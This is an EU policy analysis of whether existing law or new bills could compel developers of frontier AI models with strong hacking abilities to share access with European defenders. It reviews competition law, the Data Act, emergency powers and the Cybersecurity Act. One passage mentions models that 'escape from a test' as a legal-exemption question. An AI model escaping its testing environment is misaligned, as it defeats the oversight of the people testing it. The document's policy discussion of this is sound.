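By the time ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, politicians had been arguing for four months about whether the EU needed a new law to gain access to such models. The Commission said it had enough powers and should use them, while many MEPs wanted more. Both were partly right, because the AI Act lets the Commission test a model sold in Europe but gives defenders no right to use one. EU laws on competition, data and emergencies do little to fill that gap, and neither of the two relevant bills before the EU legislature would fill it as proposed.

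### Is existing law enough?

On 19 May Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that existing EU legislation gave the authorities the powers and practical means to handle the new models, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. She said member states and companies now had to implement it fully, though the Commission would consider doing more if necessary. Her position was reasonable in May, when the Commission's powers over model providers had not yet begun and nobody knew how well they would work. But one of the tools she named, the revised Cybersecurity Act, was still a proposal.

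Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green MEP, wanted Europe to use its market power, regulatory power and intelligence capabilities to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Bart Groothuis wanted to turn ENISA into an AI cybersecurity task force. He thought Europe had a few months at most to build its own systems. At the committee hearing on 6 May, Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian liberal, had asked for "clear rules" to protect hospitals and banks from large attacks, Agence Europe reported.

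Few of these MEPs proposed a legal right to use foreign models. The main political groups mostly called for a new strategy and investment in European developers such as France's Mistral AI. A strong European model would make American permission less important, but it would come too late for a hospital that needs to check its network this year.

Analysts disagreed too. CEPS argued in June that "the legal text mostly already covers this" but that the EU lacked the means to enforce it, most importantly an AI Office that could test models' hacking abilities itself. It also wanted new duties for platforms that distribute open models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. CEPS is largely right that the existing text covers access for evaluation. But it also complained that Anthropic gave early access to companies as large as Amazon and Apple, and nothing in the existing text would let the EU change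 that.

After the summer's hacking incidents, the debate shifted to models still in testing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Act was "not enough to regulate frontier AI models", partly because the AI Office could not restrict a model's sale. Article 93 does let the Commission restrict models, but Scannell was right that a restriction may achieve little once a model is freely available online.

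Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, thought it should be sufficient. He wanted the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption for research and testing, and said the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape from a test. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including such testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this did not give companies legal certainty. The Commission could evaluate some models before their release if its reading prevailed.

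Developers have a serious security argument against wide access. Bertuzzi reported that, according to American security agencies, Mythos needed only a few hours to find exploitable flaws in highly sensitive US government systems. Wider access would give criminals more accounts to steal and more employees to bribe. But Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates a bottleneck. The security argument is strong against giving the model to thousands of companies, but much weaker against giving it to ENISA or to a bank as secure as the American banks that already have it.

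### Competition law

Article 102 of the TFEU prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Refusing to supply can be an abuse, in which case the Commission can order the company to supply. Competition law could apply even to a model that its developer has never offered in Europe, if withholding it had foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

The test for such a refusal is strict. In *Bronner* (C-7/97, 1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a much larger rival to deliver its paper to subscribers' homes. The Court of Justice held that the rival would have to do this only if refusing was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, the refusal had no objective justification, and the delivery service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher could use the post or sell through shops and kiosks, so it had no right to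 the service.

A hospital that wanted Mythos would fail this test because it does not compete with Anthropic. A European cybersecurity firm might compete with a developer that sold its own security services, but it would first have to prove that the developer was dominant, which is difficult when OpenAI offers models with similar abilities. Those models also make it hard to call Mythos indispensable. Such a claim was probably strongest in the spring of 2026, when Mythos seemed well ahead of its rivals, but a few months' lead is weak evidence of dominance.

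The Court relaxed the test in *Android Auto* (C-233/23, 2025). Google had refused to make an Italian app for drivers of electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that if a dominant company developed its platform for other companies to use, and not solely for its own business, refusing access can be an abuse even if access is not indispensable to the company seeking it. The dominant company may still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or is technically impossible.

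The cybersecurity firm could argue that Anthropic shares Mythos with dozens of other organisations and so did not build it only for its own use. Anthropic would answer that Google had opened its platform to outside app makers in general, while Mythos was always restricted. The security exception would help Anthropic far more than it helped Google, because Anthropic restricts the model to prevent misuse. The firm would still have to prove dominance and harm to competition.

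A French bank whose American rival had the model might have a stronger claim under a different part of Article 102. Unlike the AI Act, this provision forbids a dominant supplier from treating equivalent customers differently if this puts some at a competitive disadvantage. Under *MEO* (C-525/16, 2018), the bank would have to show that the difference in treatment could distort competition between the two banks. This would be hard to prove unless lacking the model led to serious breaches or much higher costs, because customers rarely choose a bank for the model it uses to scan its software.

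Competition cases also tend to take years. The Commission can order interim measures, but only if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, so a risk of damage to hospitals would not be enough.

### The Data Act

Under the Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), public bodies can require companies to hand over data in cases of "exceptional need". ENISA can use this power, as can national authorities and the Commission. The body must show one of two things:

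- It needs the data to respond to a public emergency and cannot get them in time by other means. The Act counts a major cybersecurity incident as a possible emergency, but only if it threatens serious and lasting harm and the authorities have officially declared or determined that there is an emergency.
- Outside an emergency, it lacks specific non-personal data that it needs for a public task set out in law, and it has tried every other way of getting them, including buying them at market rates.

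A new model with dangerous abilities is not yet an emergency, so the first ground would apply only after an attack had done great damage. ENISA could try to invoke the second ground by citing its legal task of supporting Europe's cybersecurity, but it would have to name the data it needed and show that it could not do the task without them.

More fundamentally, the Data Act provides only data, while defenders want to use a model, and API access is a service. The weights are digital, but the Act defines data as a representation of "acts, facts or information", and a developer could argue that weights make the model run and don't represent any particular fact. Even if a court rejected that argument, the authority would have to erase the weights once it no longer needed them for the stated purpose, and could demand trade secrets only where strictly necessary.

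The Data Act might be more useful for obtaining what a model has found. If ransomware shut down hospitals in several countries and their governments declared an emergency, ENISA could ask an AI developer for its list of unpatched flaws in the hospitals' software. Such a list is plainly information and would be narrow enough to justify requesting. A large company would have to supply it free of charge. The Cyber Resilience Act would not require the developer to report those flaws to ENISA if they were in other companies' products.

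That power may shrink, because the Commission has proposed amending the Data Act to limit these demands to public emergencies. In June 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was still discussing the amendments, including a change on trade secrets.

### Emergency powers over the internal market

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2747) has applied since May 2026. Legislators wrote it after the COVID-19 pandemic, when countries closed borders and competed for masks. The Council can activate its emergency mode if a crisis severely disrupts free movement or supply chains indispensable to vital activities in the EU.

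A company's decision to withhold a new product would not meet this test, because it disrupts nothing that Europeans already rely on. A wave of AI-assisted attacks that closed major ports might meet it. The Council could then list the goods and services needed to deal with the crisis, and the Commission could ask companies to prioritise producing or supplying crisis-relevant goods. However, companies may decline these requests, so a developer that refused to share a model before the crisis could also refuse during it. Rules about shortages of goods would also fit an online service poorly.

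The 2023 Chips Act created a stronger power for semiconductors. Once the Council has declared a semiconductor crisis, the Commission can require some chip factories to put orders for critical sectors ahead of their other contracts. But this power covers factories with a special status under the Act, which brings benefits such as faster permits, and companies that accepted the possibility when they received public money. An American AI developer that has received no such benefits or funding from the EU is in a different position.

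### The two bills before the EU legislature

The Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026, nearly three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, says ENISA would issue early alerts, collect information about threats and provide services for managing vulnerabilities. It does not list obtaining or testing AI models among ENISA's tasks. ENISA's budget would average €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5% more than in 2025. A larger ENISA could make better use of a model like Mythos and might negotiate for access more effectively, but developers could still refuse.

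Another part of the bill would let the EU identify high-risk technology suppliers from countries that raise cybersecurity concerns and reduce its dependence on them. It would also require mobile networks to phase out these suppliers. These rules might keep a foreign AI company out of critical European systems, but they would not require it to share access to its models.

Gregorová, who wanted Mythos "at any cost", is Parliament's lead negotiator on the bill, so she is unusually well placed to propose a duty for developers to share access. But the priorities she set out in August were certification, safer supply chains, a larger operational role for ENISA and a single place to report incidents (Tar, 2026, *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*). No amendment giving ENISA or European companies a right of access to AI models appears to have become public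 by early December 2026.

EU lawmakers still have time to add an access requirement to the cybersecurity framework. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) gives a provisional timetable, with a committee vote in January 2027 and a plenary vote in March. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. An amendment telling ENISA to "assess frontier AI models" would give the agency a task but leave developers free to refuse access. To compel access, the amendment would have to require developers to provide it and set a penalty for refusing.

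Such an amendment would face resistance from governments. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026) describes member states as broadly supportive of the bill but unsure about ENISA's larger operational role, including early alerts and a planned helpdesk for ransomware victims. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether the bill had the right legal basis. Governments with doubts about these tasks would probably debate at length before giving ENISA a claim on American companies' most dangerous products.

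The other bill is the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). It would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service has enough protection from foreign control. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* adds that "Frontier AI Priority Projects" could receive special support.

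The bill is therefore mainly a plan to build European alternatives. Its criteria on foreign control may even lead public bodies to avoid some American services. There appears to be no public amendment on access to foreign models for this bill either.

The priority projects offer a simple way to secure access to future European models. Following the example of the Chips Act, legislators could require any developer that accepts support to give ENISA and critical operators early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The developer would have little ground for complaint because it would have agreed to this in exchange for a benefit. But the condition would bind Anthropic or OpenAI only if they applied for support.

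### What would a law on defensive access have to settle?

A law compelling defensive access would need a legal basis in the EU treaties. The obvious candidate is Article 114 TFEU, which allows measures that improve how the internal market works. The current Cybersecurity Act rests on it, and in 2006 the Court of Justice rejected a British challenge to using it to create ENISA (C-217/04). But the Court has also enforced limits on Article 114. In 2000 it annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising (C-376/98) because much of the ban neither removed obstacles to trade nor corrected appreciable distortions of competition.

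A law whose only stated aim was to protect Europe from hackers would be vulnerable to the same objection. Its drafters would do better to show that countries were adopting, or were likely to adopt, conflicting rules. If France required developers to serve hospitals through an API while Germany required them to serve energy companies from servers on German soil, a single EU rule would clearly help the market. If no such national laws were likely, the argument would be weaker.

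Opponents would also cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security is the "sole responsibility of each Member State". This should not prevent a law about civilian networks. NIS2 already regulates the cybersecurity of hospitals and power companies under Article 114, although attacks on them can threaten a whole country. A law that told governments how their intelligence services must use a model, or made them share secret findings with ENISA, would be much harder to defend. The European Commission states in its memorandum on the new Cybersecurity Act that the bill leaves states free to act on national security, and an access law would need a similar limit.

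#### The developer's rights

An access duty would restrict the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the right to property, including intellectual property, under Article 17. Article 52 allows such restrictions if they are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A new law could state the duty expressly, which would remedy a major weakness of using Article 93 to compel defensive access.

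*Sky Österreich* (C-283/11, 2013) shows that EU legislation can make a company share something valuable. Sky had bought exclusive rights to show certain football matches in Austria. EU law required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in news programmes and to charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access. The Court upheld the rule because the public had an interest in receiving news and the law tightly limited what the other broadcasters could take.

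An extract of at most 90 seconds affects a broadcaster's business much less than an access duty might affect an AI developer's, which suggests that legislators should keep the duty narrow. They could require developers to share API access but not weights, limit its use to finding and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems or in software the recipient maintains, and end the duty when the developer releases an equally capable model to the public. A duty to supply every European company on request would probably go too far.

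Legislators would also have to explain why milder measures were not enough, such as having the developer scan important software itself, buying access jointly with member states, or having providers follow the planned Blueprint. As long as the Blueprint has no track record, developers can argue that compulsion is premature. That argument would be much weaker if there were evidence that they had ignored the Blueprint for a year, or had kept accepting American applicants while turning away equally secure European ones.

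#### Payment

Frontier models are expensive to run, and scanning millions of lines of code takes a lot of computing power. A duty to provide this access for free would be harder to justify than the rule in *Sky Österreich*, where giving access cost Sky almost nothing. The law could instead let developers charge what they charge comparable partners, or it could follow the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest search engines to share certain data with rivals on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms".

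Most large banks could afford a fair price for access, but the volunteers who maintain widely used free software could not. The EU would have to pay for their access or require AI developers to subsidise it. Public funding seems better, because everyone who uses the software benefits from the repairs and the AI developers did not create the flaws.

#### The recipients' security

A new law would need security rules, similar to the "secure access" arrangements that Pisonero Hernández reported in ENISA's case. If it set a deadline for developers but no conditions for recipients, an organisation with weak security could gain access to a dangerous model.

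New legislation could follow Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to data to study systemic risks. A national authority first checks that the researchers can protect the data and are independent of commercial interests. If access would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken the platform's security, the platform can ask the authority to change the request, but it must suggest another way to meet the researchers' need.

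Under an access law, ENISA or a national agency could check recipients in the same way. Recipients might have to use the model only on approved computers, keep records of every session and report a stolen account at once. The developer would need the power to suspend access immediately if it saw signs of an attack, with a quick review to prevent abuse. The law should also settle who pays if criminals use a recipient's account to damage someone else's systems. Developers would have good reason to resist a duty to share access if they remained liable when customers they had not chosen were careless.

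#### Models not sold in the EU

A law that applied only to models on the EU market might not have covered Mythos Preview in April 2026. It could also give developers a reason to keep new models away from Europe for longer.

Legislators could instead place the duty on any developer that sells other AI models in the EU. *Air Transport Association of America* (C-366/10, 2011) offers some support for this approach. American airlines objected to EU charges for emissions from entire flights, including the parts over the Atlantic and the United States, but the Court upheld the charges because the airlines had chosen to use European airports. By the same reasoning, a developer that wanted to sell its chatbot in Germany would have to accept the conditions attached to that market.

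The link is weaker for AI models. An airline's emissions over the Atlantic come from the same flight that lands in Frankfurt, while a chatbot and an unreleased hacking model may share only an owner. Legislators would need evidence that the unreleased model created a serious risk in the EU and that early access for European defenders would reduce it. They would also have to decide when the duty began, since a model halfway through training may be too unreliable to be useful.

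In practice, the EU could not enforce an access-sharing law against a developer with no business in Europe, and a developer with little business there might leave. The US government could also forbid the access, as it did for 18 days in June. To avoid punishing a developer for obeying such an order, the law would need an exception for companies that had applied for an export licence and been refused.
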